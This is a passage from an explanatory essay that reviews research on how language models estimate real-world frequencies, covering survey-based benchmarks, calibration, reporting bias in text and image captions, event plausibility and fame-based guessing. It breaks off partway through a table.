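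The researchers also considered whether training after pretraining caused the low scores. Instruction-tuned models scored as well as or better than their base models, which have had only pretraining. Most models did slightly worse on the 118 tasks that mention sex or race, so training against bias may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but scores were low on the other tasks too.

### Two attempts to raise the scores

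Plečko and colleagues tried giving two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, more examples that together reflected the right frequencies. They drew 2,500 people from a drug-use survey and 2,500 from a health survey, and had another model write a short story about each person, including all the recorded facts. In one story, a 22-year-old bookshop worker has never tried marijuana. The stories therefore matched the real proportions, apart from sampling error, without stating them.

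Training on these stories helped little. On the drug-use tasks with one characteristic, Llama's stated likelihoods improved on six of the ten tasks and Mistral's on three. On the 33 drug-use tasks with several characteristics, both models scored zero before and after training. Results on the health survey were mixed, with some scores dropping to zero. The researchers had expected answer probabilities to benefit most, since the stories conveyed the frequencies through examples, but these probabilities improved only slightly and inconsistently.

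These results seem to conflict with Meinke and Evans's experiment, in which models learned proportions from just 300 profiles of teachers. But Meinke and Evans had their models complete another profile, whereas the models here read stories and then answered multiple-choice questions. They might have produced the right proportion of marijuana users if asked to write more stories, but the researchers didn't test this. The samples were also small for the harder tasks, because dividing 2,500 people by age, sex, race and education leaves very few in each group.

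The other attempt gave GPT-4.1 access to web search on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again. Eight of the 11 concerned marijuana use among groups such as people of a certain age and education. Web pages may rarely give such detailed breakdowns. The scoring also hides partial progress. If the true figure is 20%, a model that moves its estimate from 80% to 45% after searching still gets zero.

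### Do low scores mean no knowledge?

Language models have some knowledge of how often things occur and occur together. Plečko and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the models "do not contain knowledge on observational distributions", their term for these frequencies. The best average scores are well above zero, and they nearly double when the researchers ask for a likelihood instead of reading answer probabilities. A model without this knowledge couldn't gain that much from a change of question.

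Scoring above zero is also hard when an outcome is rare. If 2% of people have used some drug, the guesser who says 0% is off by only two points, so a model that says 4% gets no credit. With stated likelihoods, the lowest interval has a midpoint of 2.5%. Under the scoring rule, if an outcome affects less than 1.25% of every group, no available answer can score above zero, including the correct interval. Few of the tasks are likely to involve anything that rare (heroin use is the most likely one), but a low average score doesn't always mean large errors.

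Another baseline supports the researchers better. On the 63 tasks used for the OpenAI models, a guesser who gave the true population average for every group would score 46. If that guesser defined the zero point, every model's score would be close to zero. Someone who looked up one correct figure and applied it to every group would therefore generally do at least as well as someone who asked a model about each group. This doesn't show that models are ignorant, because the guesser has an unfair advantage. It takes the average from the survey itself, and that average is much of what the tasks test.

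GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, from April 2025, are far behind current models, but the same pattern appears in more recent work. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' simulated survey answers with real ones and included a similar baseline, the average across all demographic groups. Models were more accurate than this baseline in only seven of 164 comparisons. In 134, they beat it on a separate measure of structure, which gives a score of zero to predictions that ignore differences between groups. The models had apparently learned something about how groups differ, but their other errors outweighed the benefit.

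*Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) used a Gemini model and a GPT model to generate survey data for Colorado and Mississippi. The data generally reflected broad differences between the states, such as higher incomes, more exercise and better health in Colorado. But Gemini's data had too many people with employer health insurance in both states, GPT's had too many on Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes), and both had far too few uninsured people.

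### Right order, wrong numbers

Researchers can measure how well a model ranks people by likelihood separately from how accurate its probabilities are. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) measured both in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, for 17 models that are now well out of date. In their main task, the model got ten facts about a person from census records, such as age and education, and had to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. These facts don't determine someone's income, so a good model should often be uncertain.

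They measured ordering by the probability that a randomly chosen person who earns more than $50,000 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. They measured calibration by sorting people into ten bands by score and taking the average gap between the scores in a band and the share of people in it who earned more than $50,000. They then compared answer probabilities with stated ones.

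| Model | Ordering, answer probabilities | Ordering, stated number | Calibration error, answer probabilities | Calibration error, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
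| Logistic regression trained on census data | 0.79 | – | 0.03 | – |

Without any training on the census records, these models ranked people better than a simple statistical model trained on 1.5 million of those records, but their calibration was much worse. A model can rank people well despite poor calibration because ranking depends only on who gets the higher score. Halving all its probabilities, for example, wouldn't change the order. Good calibration alone doesn't prove knowledge either, since a model that gave everyone the population average would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell people apart.

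Base and instruction-tuned models made opposite errors in their answer probabilities. Base models gave nearly everyone a score around 50%, while instruction-tuned models often gave scores near 0% or 100%, even when the researchers provided only place of birth and race, which predict income poorly. For Llama 3 70B, instruction tuning left the ordering unchanged but shifted the model from underconfident by 0.07 on average to overconfident by 0.22.

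Asking for a number removed most of this overconfidence but made the models' rankings slightly worse. The reason is probably the same as for the marijuana question. Instruction tuning teaches a model to commit to the best answer, and a percentage can be the best answer when "yes" or "no" can't express the uncertainty. But the stated numbers weren't reliably good. At least one model was very well calibrated on each of five tasks, but it was a different model each time, so a user without real data to check against couldn't have known which to trust.

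### Whole distributions

A single percentage doesn't show how sure a model is, so *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a full prior distribution. The models picked a type, such as a bell curve, and specified its centre and spread. The 178 questions concerned salaries, private companies' funding and Americans' health. Most were about random combinations of conditions, such as the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. Few of these figures are likely to appear in any text, so a model has to estimate them from related things it has learned.

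Renda and colleagues measured the quality of an estimate by how many real cases it would take to do as well. They drew five random people (or companies, or jobs) from the relevant group and calculated what a statistician would conclude from those five alone. Overall, the models' priors were about as good as that, which is useful but not impressive. If people's weights have a standard deviation of 20 kilograms, the average weight of five random people will typically be about 9 kilograms away from the true average.

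Beating the imaginary statistician is easier than it sounds for rare conditions, because the statistician starts by treating every percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely. After seeing five people without a disease, the statistician would estimate that one person in seven has it.

The results for o4-mini show how much the value of a model's prior depends on the subject:

| Subject | Prior beats 5 real cases | Prior beats 30 real cases | Adding the prior to 5 cases helps | Adding the prior to 30 cases helps |
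|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37.0% | 8.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Company funding | 50.8% | 50.8% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
| Health | 74.3% | 37.8% | 70.4% | 50.4% |

For company funding, estimates from 30 real cases were no harder for models to beat than estimates from five. This is probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, and a sample of 30 either misses them or greatly exaggerates their share. Background knowledge is most valuable when this happens. Where a few cases give a good estimate, as they seem to for salaries, the model's prior was usually worse than the cases alone, but combining the two still helped.

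Every model family tended to overestimate. The true value fell in the lowest quarter of their distributions more than a quarter of the time. Models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, except on health. Renda and colleagues tried different instructions, sampling settings and ways of specifying the distribution, and none made much difference. Whether a researcher asks for numbers at all therefore seems to matter much more than how they ask for a distribution.

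Researchers can also infer a model's prior without asking the model for it. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths borrowed a method that psychologists use on people. They told GPT-4 the current age of a random man and asked how long he would live. In their illustration, the man is 51 and the model predicts 78. A computer then picks a random age between 1 and 78, say 32, and the model predicts the lifespan of a man of that age. They ran 100 separate chains of 12 rounds each.

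The reasoning behind the method uses Bayes' rule. Let h be a lifespan and d the man's current age. If the model draws its predictions from

p(h|d) ∝ p(d|h) p(h)

and the computer draws each new age from p(d|h), then the starting point gradually stops mattering and the predictions end up following p(h), the model's prior for lifespans.

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4 on six quantities: men's lifespans, films' earnings and running times, the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and the baking times of cakes. The model's most common values matched those from earlier experiments on people, but the overall distributions sometimes differed, most of all for pharaohs. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, apparently because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's estimates were more realistic, so it hadn't simply absorbed this popular error. The researchers compared GPT-4 with people by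 eye and didn't check it against records of actual films or cakes, so a match shows only that the model's beliefs are like ours.

The method also assumes that the model draws its answers at random from p(h|d), but the model might always give its single best guess. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines this distinction using estimates of proportions. In Zhu and Griffiths's version, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of heads, which then set the chance of heads for the next ten flips. Most chains ended near 0% or 100%, which the researchers interpret as the model's prior. But chains would also collect at the two ends if the model had a flat prior, with every chance of heads equally likely, and always gave its best guess. After seven heads in ten flips, its estimate would be 70%. Eventually all ten flips would come up the same and the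 estimate would become 0% or 100%, after which every flip would match and the estimate could never change.

### Errors that coverage doesn't explain

None of these errors shows that a model has confused how often something happens with how often people write about it, since at least three other causes could produce them.

Shrinkage toward a middle value affects people's estimates of the size of social groups as well as their estimates of deaths. In two YouGov polls, Americans estimated on average that 30% of adults are gay or lesbian (the true figure is 3%), 29% are bisexual (4%) and 21% are transgender (0.6%). On the log-odds scale, where 50% is zero, each estimate is about a quarter as far from 50% as the true figure is (0.24, 0.28 and 0.26). This simple rule fits all three estimates without the obvious explanation that these groups get a lot of attention.

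*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) argues that such errors come from general features of human judgment. In *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, Weisberg describes earlier research by some of the same people, which found no sign of causes specific to the subject beyond those in a general model of how people estimate proportions. He warns against attributing the errors to racism or fear of immigrants without a stronger test, and the same caution applies to blaming the media.

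Language models could pull their estimates toward the middle for a similar reason, because a value near the middle is a safe guess when information is poor. With depression, this would be hard to distinguish from the effect of what people write about it. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) collected 28,800 simulated responses from four models to a depression questionnaire with a maximum score of 24. In every demographic group with comparable national data, the models' average was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high. People who write about their mental health are probably more depressed than average, so the training text may well be skewed. But most people score near the bottom of the scale, so a pull toward the middle would also raise the average.

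Models may also shift their answers from what is typical toward what is ideal. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found this shift in three settings. Suppose that people exercise twice a week on average and health advice recommends four times. A model that answered "three" might be overcounting the advice in its training text, or it might be leaning toward what people ought to do. The shift also appeared with new concepts that models learned from the prompt, for which pretraining text can't have contained misleading frequencies. This is some evidence that the effect is separate from overcounting.

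Finally, the wording and layout of a question can distort the answer. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) gave models all the information they needed to work out the probabilities. In one example, someone reaches blindly into a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model has to complete the sentence with the colour of the marble. Red should get just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. In other cases, GPT-4o mini often picked whichever option came first and Llama 3.1 8B whichever came second, regardless of the numbers, and the particular words used also affected the answers.

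Since the prompt contained the exact frequencies, these models can't have been wrong about them the way someone misled by the news would be. Their error is more like ignoring a base rate than having the wrong one. Lovering and colleagues did find one influence of training text, which was how often the numerals themselves appear. Numbers ending in 5 are more common in text than numbers ending in 7, and such differences affected calibration. A model that states a percentage may therefore favour certain numbers whatever the subject.

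Both Plečko and colleagues and Cruz and colleagues averaged answer probabilities over different orders of the options, so that the order wouldn't favour one answer. But averaging can make a position effect look like a tendency to shrink estimates to the middle. If a model always picks the first option, whatever the question, its average over both orders is exactly 50%. Plečko and colleagues didn't vary the order for stated likelihoods, so a preference for certain positions could have affected those directly.

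These effects can reverse the apparent direction of an error. If something affects 10% of people, a base model with answer probabilities near 50% would seem to overestimate it greatly, and an instruction-tuned model that nearly always answers "no" would seem to underestimate it. Both might have learned from the same text, in which case the text's frequencies couldn't explain the difference.

### Telling the causes apart

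The benchmarks above compare models with the world, but don't measure how often text mentions each thing they ask about. Separating coverage from the other causes requires all three measurements for the same items: the world frequency w, the text frequency t and the model's estimate m. The question is then whether text frequency predicts the model's error once world frequency is held fixed. A simple way to answer it is to fit

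log mᵢ = a + b log wᵢ + c log tᵢ + eᵢ

across many items i, where a is a constant and e is whatever remains unexplained. (For large percentages, log-odds work better than logarithms.) The possible explanations predict different values of b and c:

| What the model does | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| Gives accurate frequencies | 1 | 0 |
| Shrinks all estimates equally | between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Copies how often text mentions things | 0 | 1 |
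| Follows the world but is also swayed by coverage | above 0 | above 0 |

Tornadoes and lightning, which had similar death tolls in the 1978 study, show how c works. The newspaper reported 36 times as many deaths from tornadoes as from lightning, and participants' estimates were 5.4 times as high for tornadoes. Because 36 to the power of 0.47 is 5.4, this pair alone would give a c of about 0.47. One pair is very weak evidence, and Pachur's reanalysis found no such effect overall.

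Leaving world frequency out of the analysis can give a badly misleading result. Common things usually get more mentions than rare ones, though not in proportion. If a model only shrinks its estimates, it will underestimate common things, which are mostly the things with many mentions. A researcher who compared errors with mentions alone might then wrongly conclude that coverage makes models underestimate things.

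Bad data about the world could also produce a positive c. For example, people may not admit to using drugs in a survey. If the survey undercounts some drugs more than others and news coverage follows real use, text frequency will predict the model's supposed errors because the model is closer to the truth than the survey. Researchers also usually can't count mentions in a model's training text, so they count them in other text, which makes the measurement of t less accurate and tends to make c look smaller than it is.

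Asking about the same thing in several ways helps with errors caused by how a question is asked. A real effect of coverage should remain when researchers reorder the options or ask for a number instead of a yes or no. To check whether a model's estimates are pulled toward an ideal, researchers can have people rate the ideal value of each item and add these ratings to the equation.

The hardest case is a model that pulls its estimates further toward the average when it was trained on less text about something. Among rare dangers, it would overestimate the obscure ones most, because its estimates for them would be the least certain. Text frequency would still predict the model's errors, but in the opposite direction, since more coverage would make its estimates of rare dangers lower and more accurate.

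## Do models miss what is too ordinary to mention?

Researchers have versions of all three measurements for the colour of bananas: the world frequency, the text frequency and the model's estimate. People think of bananas as yellow, but writers seldom mention it because readers already know. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" appears 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. A model that copied these counts and considered only the two colours would estimate that 81% of bananas are green.

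Some early models got the colour of bananas wrong. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) had RoBERTa, a model from 2019, complete a sentence about the colour of most bananas, and the model ranked green first. Much larger models mostly avoid this mistake. Models have struggled for longer with unlikely events and with details that people leave out of image captions.

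### Tests on small models

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) revisited Gordon and Van Durme's finding that web text mentions murder more often than breathing. They gave three small models prompts such as "The person is" and recorded the probabilities of the verbs that could come next. They compared these probabilities with counts from web text and with estimates of how often an American does each thing in a lifetime. The table gives each action's share of the total across all the actions they compared.

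| Source | Breathing | Being murdered | Murder relative to breathing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real life | 24% | almost 0% | almost 0 |
| Web text | 0.35% | 3.0% | 8.5 |
| BERT | 2.0% | 5.2% | 2.5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.81% | 7.9% | 9.7 |
| GPT-2 | 0.03% | 0.13% | 4.6 |

All three models gave murder more probability than breathing. Overall, the models' proportions were further from real life than the text's (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for the other two, against 2.94 for text), so Shwartz and Choi conclude that models amplify the bias in their training text. But the figures in their appendix don't fit this conclusion well for BERT. BERT came closer than text to the real shares of thinking, breathing and blinking, which make up 89% of the real total. Only RoBERTa exaggerated murder relative to breathing more than text did.

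Another limitation of the test, which Shwartz and Choi acknowledge, is that its scores aren't estimates of frequency. As with "He died of", a model can complete the prompt the way writers do and still answer a direct question correctly.

Shwartz and Choi also tried using sentences that imply ordinary facts. For example, "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that such crashes usually hurt people. They had models choose the more likely cause or effect of an event, and added "but" sentences like this one to the evidence that the models scored. This usually made the choices worse, because the models were insensitive to negation. Even without these sentences, the best model chose correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 55% for always giving the more common answer.

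Their colour test had a different problem. They hid the colour word in Wikipedia sentences that mention a coloured object, and counted a model as right if it restored the original word. In those sentences, the most common colour for bananas was green, so the test rewarded models for reproducing the reporting bias it was supposed to detect.

Paik and colleagues asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colours, on a scale from 1 to 5, and converted the ratings into proportions. They then sorted the objects into those with one typical colour (carrots), those with a few (apples) and those that could be almost any colour (cars).

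In Google's book collection, a colour word comes before 5.6% of mentions of one-colour objects, 9.7% of mentions of objects with a few colours and 20.3% of mentions of the rest. So writers mention a colour less often when it is obvious. Picking the colour that appears most often beside the object's name gives the right answer for 44% of the one-colour objects. The best of 14 text-only models, a version of RoBERTa, got 43%. The models' colour rankings also correlated more strongly with the book counts (0.63 on average) than with people's judgments (about 0.4).

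Paik and colleagues took this as evidence that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand. The evidence that obviousness caused the errors is weaker than it looks, though. The models agreed with people only slightly less about one-colour objects than about objects that can be any colour (0.40 against 0.43), even though text reports the colours of one-colour objects much less often. The human ratings also don't exactly match how often each colour occurs in the world. In them, lemons are only 73% yellow, probably in part because people who rate eleven colours tend to give some weight to unlikely ones. This matters less for identifying an object's most common colour than for estimating how common that colour is.

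### Models that also saw images

If text leaves out what anyone can see, images might supply it. Paik and colleagues tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They trained small classifiers on 311 of the objects to predict colours from the internal activations of CLIP and of text-only models, then tested the classifiers on other objects. The average correlation with people's judgments was 0.64 for CLIP and 0.55 for the best text-only model.

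*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to shape, material, size and which things appear together, using frequencies from labelled photographs. For objects with one typical colour, the most common colour in the photographs matched people's choice 80% of the time, compared with 36% for the most common colour in Wikipedia. Wikipedia's most common colour for penguins is blue, because one species is called the blue penguin. The photographs also produced errors. For example, black was the most common colour for mice because most of the mice pictured were computer mice.

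The main comparison was between BERT and Oscar, a similar model also trained on images and their captions. With prompts optimised for each model, BERT identified the most common colour for 47% of objects and Oscar for 68%. For material, the scores were 45% and 66%. The gap was smaller for shape (76% and 81%), and images made almost no difference to judgments of which of two things is larger.

But Oscar was also trained on image captions, which describe what is visible and so may mention colours and materials at different rates from ordinary prose. To separate the effect of the captions from that of the images, Zhang and colleagues trained a new BERT on Oscar's captions alone. It matched people's colour judgments better than the ordinary BERT but not as well as Oscar, so part of the benefit came from the captions and part from the images.

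Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models did no better, and conclude that the key is the data, but their results were weak evidence about scale. Before the researchers optimised the prompts, the larger BERT scored 30% on colour and the smaller one scored 12%. Afterwards, the smaller one scored 47% and the larger one still scored 30%, so the optimisation apparently failed on the larger model. Both were also tiny compared with other models that existed at the time.

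### Much larger models learned the colours

Liu and colleagues gave Paik's colour test to models trained only on text, the largest with 540 billion parameters. The table shows how often the models chose the right colour for the one-colour objects, with zero or five examples in the prompt.

| Model | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.35 billion | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 31% | 32% |
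| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 40% | 54% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 71% | 82% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 35% | 53% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44% | 73% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53% | 81% |

The book counts gave the right answer 44% of the time, and the largest models were right nearly twice as often. Many of the models' remaining errors may not be real errors. Liu and colleagues examined ten errors from the largest PaLM and considered only one, calling picnic baskets red, a clear mistake. The others seemed to come from ambiguous questions or from the way the dataset was built.

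The examples helped PaLM a lot. Five examples can't teach a model the colours of almost 200 objects, so the largest PaLM must have learned most of these colours in pretraining and failed to express them without examples. This is another case where the way a model is prompted greatly changes what it appears to believe. The smallest GPT-3 gained nothing from examples, so its errors look more like a failure to learn the colours.

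Across all 521 objects, smaller GPT-3 and PaLM models agreed more with the book counts than with people, while the largest ones agreed more with people (0.66 against 0.60 for PaLM, with five examples).

This result refutes the strong version of the claim, that a model trained only on text must get a fact wrong if writers seldom state it. The book counts covered only colour words placed just before an object's name, so they missed any longer passage that explains what colour something is. Liu and colleagues also suggest that large models may have learned what "most" means, since people who write about green bananas don't usually say that most bananas are green. If so, the models could give the right answer by following text about what is typical instead of text about particular bananas, without correcting for what writers leave out.

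Current models are far more capable, so it would be very surprising if they still got the typical colour of a banana wrong. But the test covered only which colour is most common, not how common it is. A model that put the share of green bananas at 40% would still pass. This result therefore doesn't rule out the weaker claim that unreported facts distort a model's estimates of proportions.

A model that has learned an object's usual colour could also rely on it too much. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) tests this in models that take images, using line drawings of 220 familiar objects. It fills between 0% and 100% of each object with either its usual colour or a wrong one, then asks the model to name the object's colour. If the model starts calling an apple red at a lower percentage of red than it does an unfamiliar shape, what it has learned about apples is influencing its answer.

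### Unlikely events and impossible events

Events are harder than colours because there are far more of them and few have a standard description. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on 1,215 pairs of sentences. Each pair describes a plausible event and a less plausible or impossible one. In most pairs, the two sentences contain the same words and only the roles change, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Common words make a sentence more probable whatever it means, so using the same words in both sentences controls for word frequency.

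For each sentence, the researchers added up the log probabilities the model gave its words. They counted the model as correct if the plausible sentence got the higher total. The human scores come from people's average ratings of the same sentences.

| Example of a pair | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 100% | 93–98% |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 99% | 86–93% |
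| The cop is arresting the criminal / The criminal is arresting the cop | 100% | 79–89% |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 95% | 74–84% |

Models almost always recognised impossible events but did considerably worse when the alternative was merely unlikely. In a wider set of seven models, larger ones did better on pairs like the nanny and the boy, but even the largest did much worse than people.

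Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias could explain the gap. People write about unlikely events disproportionately often, so a model may learn to predict them as often as likely ones. But almost nobody writes about impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, so the model correctly gives sentences about them a low probability.

This is plausible, but they didn't count how often text describes either version of each event. Another possible explanation is that people see less difference between the two sentences in the unlikely pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings of the two sentences differed by an average of 0.78 for pairs like the teacher and the laptop, and 0.38 for pairs like the nanny and the boy. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings of the police pairs differed by 0.76 and models still made more errors on them. However, there were only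 38 police pairs.

The individual errors give mixed support to reporting bias as an explanation. At least three of the five models scored a child scolding a principal higher than a principal scolding a child, perhaps because writers favour unusual events. But most models also scored a trainee teaching a craftsman higher than a craftsman teaching a trainee, though writers have no obvious reason to favour the first. The models' scores also depended heavily on word choice. When the researchers replaced the main words with near-synonyms, such as "instructor" for "teacher", people's ratings hardly changed (a correlation of 0.90 between the two versions), while the correlations for models were between 0.27 and 0.56.

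### When related words mislead

In Kauf's tests, the right answer was always a typical event, so a model could succeed by recognising what is typical, without distinguishing the possible from the impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separated typicality from possibility by changing the last word of sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "patient" or "guest" makes the event atypical but still possible, while "medication" or "stamp" makes it impossible. "Patient" and "medication" are related to the rest of the sentence, and the other two words aren't.

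They tested 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral, on 154 sets of English sentences. They also tested the models trained on Mandarin on 57 similar sets in Mandarin. When the possible event was also typical, models usually gave it a higher probability than the impossible one. Models did worse when the possible event was atypical, and worse still when the impossible word was related to the context. In the hardest comparison, "guest" against "medication", every model performed at or below chance. On average, models in both languages favoured the impossible sentence more than half the time.

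Michaelov and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters throughout training. Accuracy on the comparison between "guest" and "medication" never rose above chance, and the larger models, if anything, got worse as training went on. Accuracy on the other English comparisons generally rose with training, and the largest models ended up the most accurate.

Michaelov and colleagues argue that sensitivity to typical events and related words may explain much of the earlier success. Typicality is the more convincing explanation for Kauf's swapped sentences, because "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words and so can't be distinguished by whether related words are present. Relatedness could explain more of the results for the actor, since "award" is more closely related to actors than "battle" is.

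Word association can cause the same kind of error as reporting bias. A model can prefer a sentence about a medication discovering a cure because "medication" often appears near "cure" and "disease", even if nobody has overreported such an event.

The findings cover only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something only a living thing could do. They also concern the probabilities that base models give to sentences, not answers to direct questions. Some evidence suggests that models have information about plausibility that sentence probabilities don't fully show. Kauf and colleagues trained classifiers on their models' internal activations, and the classifiers separated possible from impossible events almost perfectly, though they again did less well on unlikely events. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) also reports that models' internal representations reflect people's ratings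 of how probable events are.

### What captions leave out

Images can show a model that bananas are yellow even when no one mentions the colour. But models that combine images with language learn to connect the two largely from captions, so leaving a fact out of captions can affect what they learn even when the fact is visible in the images.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* examines four things that captions tend to omit: where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and whether something happens before or after an event. Kamath and colleagues searched about two billion captioned web images for relevant words, then checked samples by hand to exclude irrelevant uses such as "jeans under $25". They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions describe spatial relations and 1.7% give a count. For comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

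They set colour aside because it is easier to learn. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model can combine what it learns from different captions even if it seldom sees a particular pairing. It can't do this as easily with "before a game" and "before an exam", because the two scenes look nothing alike.

The models had to choose the right caption for an image or, in some counting tests, give a number. People found these tasks trivial. Versions of CLIP trained on the web captions did only slightly better than chance on spatial relations and temporal order. They did worse than chance on absence because they ignored the word "not". Across 32 versions with different amounts of data and numbers of parameters, greater scale helped somewhat with counting, hardly at all with absence, and not at all with spatial relations or temporal order.

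This is good evidence that more captions of the same kind won't solve the problem, but the results for commercial models don't fully support the paper's title. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on spatial relations, 97% on before and after, 88% on counting and 65% on absence. It was probably much larger than the CLIP models, but its developer may also have collected better data, and we can't tell how much each contributed without the details of its training. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

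A small experiment gives the clearest evidence that people omit these things by choice. Kamath and colleagues had participants caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the ordinary instructions from an existing dataset, two captions mentioned something absent and two described what came before or after the moment shown. When participants were asked for these details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Requiring longer captions, without asking for anything specific, produced more counts and spatial relations but no mentions of absence or time.

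Having a language model write the captions didn't remove the problem. One training set contained many descriptions by GPT-4, which had been told to include counts and positions. Words for counts and positions were more common in this set than in an older set of human captions, but many of the descriptions were wrong, for example saying "left" where the image showed "right". After the researchers excluded such errors, only 6% of the captions gave a correct count, compared with 10% in the human set.

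## Do models take famous things to be bigger or likelier?

Writers leave out the usual colour of bananas, but with named things, they tend to write more about the bigger ones. Newspapers mention big cities more often than small ones, for example, so someone who knew only how often people write about two cities could make a decent guess at which is bigger. Language models appear to guess this way too, sometimes even when they could give the right figures if asked for them. The guesses do little harm where fame and size go together, but they mislead when something is famous for other reasons.

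### When fame is a fair guide

In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. All of the Germans did, although they knew less about American cities. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half hadn't heard of San Antonio.

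Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain this with the recognition heuristic. Someone who recognises only one of two things infers that it has the higher value, whether the question is about population, height or wealth. This works if large things get more coverage and people recognise the names they have read. To check both links, they counted the Chicago Tribune articles that mentioned each German city with more than 100,000 people, and asked 67 Chicago residents which of those cities they had heard of. They repeated the analysis for American cities with the German newspaper Die Zeit and 30 students in Salzburg.

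| Correlation between | German cities | American cities |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper mentions and population | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Newspaper mentions and recognition | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Recognition and population | 0.60 | 0.66 |

In both cases, recognition followed the newspaper's coverage more closely than population. Essen and Dortmund are large cities that got little coverage, and their recognition rates were low.

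How well the heuristic works for a given person and subject depends on the recognition validity:

α = R / (R + W)

Among the pairs in which a person recognises exactly one thing, α is the share in which that thing has the higher value. The heuristic helps if α is above 0.5 and misleads if it is below. Among 20 residents of Berlin, α averaged 0.95 for the ten largest Indian cities, 0.85 for the ten highest mountains and 0.64 for the ten largest seas. α may be lower elsewhere, because things become famous for many reasons besides size. People may know a city because it was once a capital, or a neighbourhood for its crime or restaurants.

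The heuristic also stops working for someone who recognises everything. Suppose a test covers 100 cities, α is 0.8, and people who recognise both cities in a pair choose correctly 60% of the time. Someone who recognises all 100 cities will score 60%. Someone who recognises only 50 will recognise exactly one city in about half of the pairs, both in a quarter and neither in a quarter, and will score

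0.505 × 0.8 + 0.247 × 0.6 + 0.247 × 0.5 ≈ 0.68

A large language model has seen the name of almost every city, so it is more like the person who recognises them all. It could still use a graded version of the heuristic and pick the more familiar name.

Repetition alone can make people think that a city is large. Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave 16 people in Munich weekly tests on American cities, which repeated the names but gave no information about size. By the fourth week, when participants compared a city they knew only from the experiment with one they had never seen, they chose the repeated city as larger 74% of the time. Their accuracy on repeated questions fell from 74.8% to 71.3%, but with so few people, this small drop is weaker evidence than the preference for repeated names.

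People don't always trust recognition, though. About 90% of choices in Goldstein and Gigerenzer's experiments fitted the heuristic, but *The Simple Life* describes later work that found less agreement when recognition validity was low. It also describes a challenge by Oppenheimer, who asked people to compare a small local city with an unknown one. People have an obvious reason to recognise a nearby city that has nothing to do with its population.

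### Do models know what is famous?

A model can use fame as a guide only if it has some sense of how famous things are. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested for this sense in OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They counted how often the names of people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens of that text. From a random sample of 5,000 entities of each type, they kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest, 2,000 in all.

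They then asked two OLMo models to score each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000. They also asked the models to choose the more popular of two entities, and the researchers combined these choices into a ranking. The table shows how closely each ranking matched pretraining exposure, the number of mentions in the training text. It also includes a ranking by Wikipedia page views.

| Ranking | All entities | Least mentioned | Most mentioned |
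|---|---|---|---|
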